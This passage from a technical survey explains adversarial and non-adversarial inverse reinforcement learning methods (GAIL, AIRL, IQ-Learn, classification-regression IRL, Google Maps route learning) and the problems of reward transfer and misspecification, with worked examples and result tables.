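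Σ ρ_E(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ ρ_π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))

The best discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting it into the discriminator's objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. This divergence is zero only when the measures are equal.

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, work the same way. One network produces images, for instance, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Ho and Ermon therefore called their method generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It repeats three steps:

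1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
3. Improve the policy with a small step of reinforcement learning, using −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.

The third step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. The learner needs recordings and an environment to practise in, but not the transition probabilities.

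Suppose the learner in the two rooms begins by pressing each button half of the time. The first round then looks like this:

| | Left, button 1 | Left, button 2 | Right, button 1 | Right, button 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's occupancy | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Learner's occupancy | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best D | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Reward for the learner | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.44 |

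Button 2 earns more in both rooms, so the learner starts to press it more often.

When the learner matches the expert, the best D is 0.5 for every pair. The reward is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal. The best discriminator at this point therefore contains no information about what the expert wants. Discriminators from earlier rounds give different values to different pairs, but those values depend on the learner's policy at the time as well as the expert's.

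Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with different numbers of demonstrations. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the hardest, which was teaching a humanoid to move, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Feature matching did worse than random actions on a task with a four-legged ant. Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

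GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon found that it needed about as much as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that so much trial and error can be risky on physical machines and computationally demanding in simulation.

### A discriminator that keeps the reward

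Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would survive the training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds on theoretical work by Finn and others and gives the discriminator a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) )

The learner trains f and fills in π from its current policy. The policy's reward is

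log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

which is f plus the usual entropy bonus, so the policy step works on the maximum entropy forward problem with f as the reward. Fu and colleagues also showed that, when the policy is soft-optimal for f, the discriminator's gradient matches that of maximum causal entropy IRL.

When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere. But this now requires exp(f) to equal π, so f is log π_E, the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is not constant even though D is.

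This f is still a poor reward for a new environment, since it is the one that kept an agent pressing button 2 after the rewiring. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward to keep, and the terms with h have the form of potential shaping. For the expert that presses button 2 in 90 per cent of cases, log π_E is −2.30 for any move to Left and −0.11 for any move to Right. This gives four equations:

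- Left to Left: g(Left) + 0.9h(Left) − h(Left) = −2.30
- Left to Right: g(Left) + 0.9h(Right) − h(Left) = −0.11
- Right to Left: g(Right) + 0.9h(Left) − h(Right) = −2.30
- Right to Right: g(Right) + 0.9h(Right) − h(Right) = −0.11

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h(Right) − h(Left) = 2.44. Subtracting the second from the fourth shows that g(Right) − g(Left) is also 2.44. So g is the room reward, and a new agent that optimizes g after the rewiring goes to Right.

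Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the expert's value function plus a constant, under the following conditions:

- The expert is soft-optimal, and training reaches the point where f = log π_E.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and the learner restricts g in the same way.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state, or one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of links also counts.

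The second condition is the strongest. If the expert had simply liked button 2, AIRL would still have returned the room reward.

When transitions are random, a case that Fu and colleagues covered in a related theorem, the link condition can hold even though the agent's behaviour can't reveal a reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. Two of them lead only to themselves, and the third links them all by leading to each of the three with equal probability. But if chance alone decides where the agent goes, the agent never makes a meaningful choice, so its behaviour carries no information about the reward.

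Let P be the transition table under the expert's policy. Zhang and colleagues instead require P − I to have a rank one less than the number of states, with a discount factor close to 1. This isn't sufficient either. The earlier environment where day and night always alternate meets the condition as long as the expert can get from any state to any other, yet behaviour there doesn't identify the reward. The condition from Cao and colleagues is safer because it depends on what the agent's actions can change, while P averages over those actions.

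### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and a wall forces it to go around on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged ant learns to run forward, and in the test its two front legs are disabled and shrunk. The learners inferred a reward in the training environment and then used it to train a new policy in the test environment. GAIL yields no usable reward, so Fu and colleagues transferred its trained policy instead. GAN-GCL is an adversarial form of guided cost learning that classifies whole paths.

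| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved unchanged | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, a policy trained on the reward from state-only AIRL did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, but it scored only 41 per cent of what it scored with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because GAIL's policy was not retrained in the new environment. AIRL with a state-action reward is a better control, because its policy was retrained there and still failed. This suggests that restricting the reward to depend only on the state made the difference.

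That restriction can lower performance when the learned reward doesn't need to transfer. On the standard half-cheetah task, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,643 for GAIL. Across the four standard tasks, unrestricted AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well.

### Unstable training

Later researchers had trouble reproducing AIRL's good transfer. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several papers from 2020 to 2022 that reported poor results, and argue that the training is at fault, not the framework. To support this, they prove that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments with random transition tables. But real environments are much more regular (a robot can move only to nearby positions), and the rank condition isn't sufficient to show that the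 reward is identifiable.

Zhang and colleagues' practical advice is more convincing. They infer the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, and then train the new policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. They report that this combination transfers much better. The reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL can affect the reward it recovers. Using SAC there improves imitation, but if the expert had no entropy bonus, the inferred reward will include the difference, which depends on the original environment's transition rules.

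The adversarial set-up also causes instability, because the policy and the reward keep changing in response to each other. Fu and colleagues noticed that a reward can "forget" what it taught an earlier policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. To reduce this effect, they trained the discriminator on paths from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a line of research on making GAIL more stable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also says that alternating between reward and policy updates often makes training unstable. Its method limits each reward update so that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls. The method matched or beat leading alternatives on simulated robots and in modelling real animal behaviour.

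### Do the rewards transfer?

*ConTraIRL* (2026) tested an earlier method, TraIRL, on four simulated bodies. TraIRL reached 96 to 98 per cent of the expert's return when only the transition rules changed, but only 50 to 57 per cent when the goal changed too. The paper's own method, which learns separate representations of dynamics and goals, reached 93 to 97 per cent.

Results on real data are less encouraging. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells and described each situation with 20 features, such as ice thickness, waves and the position of the destination. To test transfer, they froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch and counted how often the agent reached destinations absent from the training data.

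Their main "AIRL" model leaves out π and the shaping terms, and uses the discriminator's log-odds as the reward. New agents trained on it reached 59 per cent of destinations. GAIL's frozen discriminator did about as well, and AIRL in Fu and colleagues' original form did best. The ranking fits the theory, but GAIL's result shows that a discriminator can still be useful in practice, presumably because training stops well before D reaches 0.5 everywhere.

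The ranking reversed when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used the rewards to generate whole routes. Maximum causal entropy with a linear reward had been worst at transfer but produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the correct length. The main AIRL model's routes were 12 to 14 times too long. Neither test shows whether a reward captures what the captains wanted, because nobody knows their true reward and an agent can reach port without sharing their caution about ice.

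Demonstrations from several environments would reduce the need to assume a state-only reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if the learner chooses the environments well, then after n rounds of demonstrations its worst loss across them falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. But the proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an assumption that neural-network rewards were meant to remove.

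### Is it better than cloning?

Behavioural cloning remains the alternative when only a policy is needed. A cloned policy's mistakes compound once it leaves the recorded states, whereas an adversarial learner practises in the states it reaches. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) introduces DAIL, an adversarial method that scored 0.88 on the ant and 0.97 on a two-legged walker, compared with 0.23 and 0.04 for cloning. These scores show what adversarial training can achieve, but they don't measure how well the original GAIL performs.

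The theoretical advantage is smaller. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the number of demonstrations needed for a tolerated loss ε grows in proportion to 1/ε in deterministic systems and 1/ε² in random ones, for both cloning and adversarial learning. But cloning has to estimate the expert's policy, while the adversarial learner in this analysis searches over rewards and learns the transition rules. The better choice therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's comparison.

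Cloning predicted the Arctic ships' next moves better than GAIL did. The best model in that comparison was a neural network trained to predict each move from the voyage so far. Its average log-probability for the ship's real move was −0.82, compared with −1.38 for GAIL, which correspond to typical probabilities of 44 and 25 per cent. This measure favours cloning because cloning maximises it directly, whereas GAIL is trained to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there.

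## Can the reward be learned without repeatedly solving the forward problem?

Behavioural cloning never solves the forward problem, but it doesn't produce a reward either. Most methods that do produce one adjust the reward in an outer loop and, after each adjustment, compute a new policy in an inner loop. Guided cost learning and GAIL reduce the inner loop to a few policy updates, but their training can be unstable. Other methods remove the inner loop or make it fast enough to repeat.

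### What the inner loop costs

Economists faced this problem early. Rust's 1988 nested fixed point algorithm searches for the reward parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and it solves the soft Bellman equations again for every set of parameters it tries. The usual solution method needs only a few steps for each candidate reward, but Rawat and Rust estimate that each step takes about N³ operations for N states, or a trillion operations for 10,000 states.

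If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it also has to explore. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that in the worst case a standard IRL algorithm needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a tree in which the expert always turns left. An intermediate reward may give +1 to both the expert's leaf and, by accident, another leaf. A learner trying to maximise this reward has to search the whole tree for the second leaf, although finding it doesn't help the learner imitate the expert. With two actions, the tree has about a million leaves after 20 steps and about 10¹⁵ after 50.

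### Inverse soft Q-learning

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the inner loop by searching over action-value functions instead of rewards. Any function Q implies exactly one reward, which comes from running the soft Bellman equations in reverse:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over all actions a

The soft-optimal policy for r_Q is exp(Q − V), so Q gives both the reward and the solution to its forward problem. ValueWalk uses the same rearrangement with an ordinary maximum instead of a soft one.

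The objective follows from Ho and Ermon's, where the inner loop has to compute the highest reward plus entropy that any policy could achieve. For r_Q, this is simply V(s₀), the soft value of the starting state. The learner therefore solves

maximise over Q: Σ ρ_E(s, a) φ(r_Q(s, a)) − E[V(s₀)]

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, and φ is a concave function that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Garg and colleagues mostly used φ(r) = r − c r², where c sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The objective is concave in Q, so every local maximum is also a global one, but this can fail when a neural network represents Q. With continuous actions, computing the sum inside V is impractical, so the learner trains a separate policy network to approximate exp(Q − V).

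Without the penalty, this objective is nearly behavioural cloning. Along the expert's path, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) telescopes to V(s₀), which leaves Σ ρ_E(s, a) [Q(s, a) − V(s)], the log-probability of the expert's actions. The transition probabilities affect the solution only through the penalty, which also determines which of the compatible rewards the learner recovers.

For example, suppose the expert in the two rooms starts in Left and presses button 2 with probability 0.9 in either room. As the penalty becomes very weak, the policy approaches the expert's, and the reward approaches the compatible one with the smallest average square over the expert's behaviour. In Left, this reward is −1.98 for button 1 and −0.49 for button 2. In Right, it is −1.19 and 0.30. The reward is therefore higher in Right than in Left for each button, and higher for button 2 than for button 1 in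 each room. After the rewiring, its optimal policy still presses button 2 and ends up in Left. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents straightforward transfer.

As an imitation method, IQ-Learn was a clear advance in 2021. It came close to the expert on five simulated robots, using one demonstration for each. On the humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game and about 300,000 steps of practice, it matched the expert at Space Invaders and nearly matched it at Pong and Breakout.

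In later tests for *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) found IQ-Learn's training unstable. They could not reproduce its published scores on two of the robots, so they reported the published scores instead. Their version of GAIL, which used a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 3,016 on the humanoid, so part of IQ-Learn's lead there probably came from being compared with a weaker version of GAIL.

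The evidence about the rewards themselves is mixed too. On one robot, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but this was measured in the environment where the expert acted. Rawat and Rust report that the developers of GLADIUS, a 2025 estimator, also object that methods such as IQ-Learn and GAIL fit the Bellman equation only where the expert goes, which leaves the Q values elsewhere undetermined. GLADIUS fixes the reward of one action in each state and trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) extends IQ-Learn to several agents.

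### Classification followed by regression

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller noticed that the expert's choice probabilities already contain much of what the inner loop computes. With the entropy weight σ at 1,

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

so the frequencies of two actions reveal the difference in their values. Hotz and Miller first estimate the probabilities from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the researcher can then compute the discounted feature totals under the estimated policy once, together with a correction for the hidden rewards, and fit the weights as in an ordinary model of one-off choices. This takes one system of linear equations per feature and one more for the correction, however many weights the search tries.

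This saving in computation makes the estimated weights less accurate, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into them. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this error in 2002 by using the fitted reward to update the probabilities and then fitting again. If repeating these steps converges, it gives the same estimate as maximising the likelihood of the choices with Rust's nested algorithm.

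van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, apply the same idea without requiring a weighted sum of features. They start from log π, one of the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. The user then supplies a normalisation in the form of a reference policy μ whose average reward is zero in every state. The algorithm looks for the potential that turns log π into a reward with this property:

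1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and let û(s, a) be the logarithm of its predicted probability.
2. Start with v(s, a) = 0 everywhere.
3. For each recorded transition from s to s′, compute y = Σ μ(b | s′) [γ v(s′, b) − û(s′, b)], summing over all actions b.
4. Train a regression to predict y from s and a, and make its prediction the new v. Repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Return r(s, a) = û(s, a) − γ v(s, a) + Σ μ(b | s) [γ v(s, b) − û(s, b)].

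At the end, v(s, a) is the average soft value of the next state under the normalised reward. Any classifier and any regression method works, including neural networks, and the learner needs only recorded transitions.

Suppose the expert in the two rooms presses button 2 90 per cent of the time in Left but only 50 per cent in Right, and let μ always press button 1, which means we assume button 1 has zero reward. Classification gives button 2 an advantage in Q of 2.20 in Left and 0 in Right. Button 1 leads to the same future from either room, but the expert presses it less often in Left, so Left must be worth log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 more than Right. Pressing button 2 gives up 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.45 of this future value. The reward for button 2 must therefore be 2.20 + 1.45 = 3.65 in Left and 1.45 in Right.

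The number of regressions needed grows only with log n for n observations, because each round shrinks the remaining error in v by at least the factor γ. More rounds are needed when the expert is more patient, meaning γ is closer to 1. Guaranteeing a 100-fold reduction in the error takes 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99.

The method assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, the discount factor is known and the normalisation is right. The recordings must also cover the actions that μ would take. If these conditions hold and the regression models are flexible enough to represent each round's target, the error in the reward falls roughly as 1/√n. Because the algorithm uses logarithms, small errors in the probabilities of rare actions can cause large errors in û. If the expert takes an action 1 per cent of the time and the classifier predicts 0.1 per cent, û is off by 2.30, the same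 error as predicting 10 per cent for an action the expert always takes.

van der Laan and colleagues tested a more general version, GenPQR, in a synthetic environment where one action truly earns zero. They compared it with DeepPQR, an older two-step method that learns the zero-reward action's value only from the transitions where the expert took that action. With 200 trajectories in which this action was rare, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common zero-reward action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. GenPQR also took about 30 per cent less time.

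In that comparison, both methods took their estimate of the expert's policy from AIRL, so they still depended on an adversarial loop, one stage earlier. Another test used plain behavioral cloning for the first stage. In that test, GenPQR also received separate data on the average reward in each state, which cut its error from 0.44 to 0.21.

### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng and colleagues keep the maximum likelihood objective but never wait for the policy to catch up with the reward. Each round of their algorithm does the following:

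1. Estimate the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these values.
3. Draw one of the expert's recordings and one run of the new policy.
4. Change the reward parameters a little, to raise the total reward of the recording relative to that of the run.

The last step is the usual maximum entropy gradient, except that the run comes from a policy that lags behind the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues proved that if the reward changes slowly enough, then after K rounds both the average gap between the two policies and the average squared gradient of the likelihood are of order 1/√K. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm therefore approaches the best weights. For other rewards, it may settle at a local optimum. *Understanding Inverse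 Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) strengthens the guarantee for neural-network rewards, but only if the network is wide enough.

Guided cost learning had alternated partial updates in a similar way, so the main theoretical gain is the proof. The experiments also suggest a practical gain. Zeng and colleagues repeated Fu and colleagues' transfer test, in which a reward learned from a healthy ant is used to train an ant that has lost the use of two legs. Each learned reward came from a single demonstration. An ant trained on their state-only reward scored 188, compared with 130 for AIRL, −1 for IQ-Learn and 320 for the true reward. One would expect IQ-Learn to fail this test, because its reward depends on the healthy ant's dynamics.

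### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues aim to reduce exploration. The recordings show which states a good policy passes through, so the learner can practise from those states instead of finding them by trial and error. One of their algorithms starts at the last step, where it places the learner in states that the expert reached and chooses a policy for that step alone. It then does the same for each earlier step, keeping the later policy fixed, until it reaches the start. In the tree, the learner would begin one turn from the expert's leaf and never search the other branches.

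Each stage needs a number of interactions that grows with the cube of the task's length, whereas the standard approach can need exponentially many. But a learner that has practised only in the expert's states may fail to recover from an early mistake. For a task of T steps and an average training error of ε, the upper bound on the loss is εT², compared with εT for standard IRL. With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, these bounds are 100 and 1. The two errors are measured over different sets of states, so the bounds are not strictly comparable, but they show how quickly mistakes can compound.

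Swamy and colleagues therefore recommend FILTER, which starts some practice runs in states the expert visited and the rest at the usual start. FILTER learned faster than a much improved version of GAIL in four of five simulated environments. An even mixture of the two starts worked best for walking robots, but starting every run in an expert state worked better in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

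All of this requires a simulator that can put the learner into any chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids this by adding the expert's transitions to the stored experience from which the learner updates its policy. The learner then finds out which states are valuable without starting in them. On simulated robots, it reached the expert's level much sooner.

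### Route planning in Google Maps

The largest application, described in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), still solves the forward problem, but with less computation. Its road network has 200 million states, and every destination defines a separate forward problem. The reward, fitted to the 110 million trips, combines a neural network with one adjustable number for every road segment. These numbers make up nearly all of the reward's 360 million parameters.

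A method such as IQ-Learn would not have suited this task because it learns Q values, which depend on the destination. A reward table needs only one entry for each road segment and turn, but a table of Q values would need one for each destination as well, making it larger by a factor of the number of states. A learned reward also makes the service fast, because Google can compute the reward of every segment in advance and answer each request with an ordinary route search. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every route.

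Most of the savings in training came from four changes:

- The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel.
- They merged any segment that has only one exit with the next one, and split junctions with unusually many exits. This made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the routes.
- They started the maximum entropy calculation from the value of the best route to the destination, which a standard route search finds quickly. This saved a further 16 per cent.
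- They used the soft-optimal policy only for the first H steps away from the recorded route and assumed the best route from there on.

The last change makes several older methods special cases of the algorithm. With H = 0 it is a form of maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is the action-level model of Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may choose routes this way, comparing many alternatives nearby but planning the rest only roughly. Training the final model still took 1.4 GPU-years on a large cluster.

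The headline gain of 16 to 24 per cent is in the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matches the traveller's. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a test in nine metropolitan areas. Both gains are measured against a rule that minimises travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The worldwide gain for driving was only about 4 per cent when measured by the overlap between the recommended and actual routes, which counts partial matches.

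| Method (nine metropolitan areas) | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted sum of features | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy, full reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| H-step method, full reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The richer reward accounts for more of the improvement than the new algorithm does. The H-step method leads the next-best IRL method by about 0.2 percentage points for each kind of vehicle, which the researchers count as significant using a threshold of 0.122 instead of the customary 0.05. The new algorithm mainly makes training on this scale practical.

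Not all of the 360 million numbers reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward there that cancelled the penalty. This improves the routes, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer gated roads. The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation at the time, so some of the matches may reflect drivers following the app's earlier recommendations.

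## What happens when the expert does not choose as the method assumes?

The Google Maps model gave a large reward to a gated road in Nottingham because drivers knew the gate was open but the map did not show that it was. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between how the expert chooses and how the algorithm assumes it chooses.

Even with the right model of the expert, an algorithm may find many rewards that fit the behaviour, but the true one is among them. Misspecification is a different problem from this ambiguity, because a wrong model may make the true reward fit badly. More recordings then only increase the apparent evidence for a wrong reward.

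### A detour that looks like a preference

Suppose a driver can get to work by a direct road of 2 km or a detour of 4 km, and each kilometre reduces the reward by 1. While the driver's trips are being recorded, a flood reduces the reward for the direct road by a further 5. The driver can see the flood, but it isn't in the data. The direct road now has a reward of −7 and the detour −4, so a soft-optimal driver takes the detour on about 95 per cent of trips.

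Suppose the learner knows how much distance lowers the driver's reward but does not know about the flood. The driver's choices imply that the detour is better by 3, although its length makes it worse by 2. The learner therefore infers that the driver likes the detour for its own sake, by an amount of 5. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.47 after 100 trips and 0.047 after 10,000. The true reward, which includes no such liking, predicts the direct road on 88 per cent of trips when the flood is left out of the model, so the evidence against it grows as more trips are recorded. When the flood recedes, an agent trained on the inferred reward keeps taking the detour and loses 2 on every trip.

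The driver in this example behaved exactly as the soft-optimal model of noisy choice predicts. The learner went wrong because it lacked information the driver had. Leaving out another agent, such as a slow lorry on the direct road, could cause the same error.

### Mistakes or missing observations?

An expert who responds to a hazard that comes and goes looks inconsistent if the records omit the hazard. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose Treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is better and that the doctors choose badly a quarter of the time. Someone who trusts the doctors more than the records would conclude that an observation is missing.

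One method measures how much information would have to be missing for the experts to be near-optimal. It first fits one reward to all the recordings in the usual way. It then freezes this reward and gives each recording its own correction, with a penalty that keeps corrections small and confines them to a few kinds of situation. The average size of the corrections measures the missing information.

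In three simulated navigation tasks, the expert used one or two hidden signals to decide which way to turn. At the turning points, the single reward predicted 59 to 68 per cent of actions correctly, and the corrected rewards predicted at least 97 per cent. The correction averaged 1.2 and 1.1 in the two tasks with one hidden signal, and 2.7 in the task with two independent signals. Benac and colleagues then hid features in a cancer treatment simulator and in real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure.

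| Data | Features the learner sees | Accuracy, single reward | Accuracy, with corrections | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | all but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
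| Intensive care | time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The gain in accuracy on the intensive-care data is weak evidence, because each patient's stay has its own 120 adjustable numbers. The last column is more convincing, because the corrections shrink when the learner is given useful features and barely change when it is given weak ones. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors chose well, but real mistakes would also require corrections, so the 5.63 that remains with all recorded features could reflect missing observations, errors or both.

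### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine a person's reward. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner is given the exact policy and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. It cannot rule out any reward, because for each one some planner produces the observed policy.

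If an expert in the two rooms always presses button 2, for example, the possible explanations include these:

- It wants to be in Right and plans well.
- It wants to be in Left and plans as badly as possible.
- It has a reward of zero everywhere and presses button 2 regardless.
- It gets a reward for pressing button 2 and looks no further than the next press.

Rewiring the buttons doesn't separate the first two explanations, because both experts would switch to button 1.

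A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short piece of code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
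2. A short piece of code also turns the policy into a useless explanation, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy". Useless explanations are therefore among the simplest.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

They also argue that a sensible explanation of a human is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language. But the third step is serious by itself, because an agent that maximises the opposite of what somebody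 wants produces the worst possible result for that person.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. In the two-room example, we could assume that the expert earns more of its own reward than it would by pressing buttons at random. This rules out the second and third explanations, and rewiring the buttons then separates the first from the fourth.

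Evidence from outside the demonstrations can help too. If we pay the expert enough for time spent in Left, a good planner goes there and the worst possible planner stays away. This test assumes the expert plans the same way for pay as for its own goals. We can also specify the likely biases, as Owain Evans and colleagues did when they inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Learning the planner from data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

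### Which wrong models are harmless?

Most methods assume that the expert chooses actions in one particular way, so it matters how wrong this assumption can be before it does harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the three standard models of expert behavior, assuming unlimited data. The table shows which experts a learner can model incorrectly and still get the right answer.

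| Model the learner assumes | Optimal policies still correct | Ranking of all policies still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | no other expert | no other expert |
| Action-level exponential rule, as in Bayesian IRL | any expert that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | same rule with a different α |
| Soft-optimal expert | some others, with no simple description | same rule with a different σ |

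The action-level rule is the most robust to wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses, because the learner can find the best action in each state from how often the expert takes it. A wrong α or σ only rescales the inferred reward.

Mistaking one of the two noisy models for the other can make a learner rank rewards in the wrong order. Suppose door A leads to a room with one button worth 1, and door B to a room with ten buttons worth 0 each. The agent presses one button and the run ends, with no discounting. For a soft-optimal expert with σ = 1, the room behind A has a value of 1 and the room behind B a value of log 10, or 2.30, because the entropy bonus rewards having many options. The expert therefore chooses B 79 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes the action-level rule infers that each of B's buttons is worth 1.30 more than A's, when it is worth 1 less.

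### Errors in the discount factor and the transitions

None of the three models is robust to wrong transition probabilities. None is robust to a wrong discount factor either, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that however small the error of either kind, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more away from the true one on their scale from 0 to 1. Two years earlier, they had expected small errors of this kind to do little harm. At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 after differences that don't affect the ranking of policies are removed.

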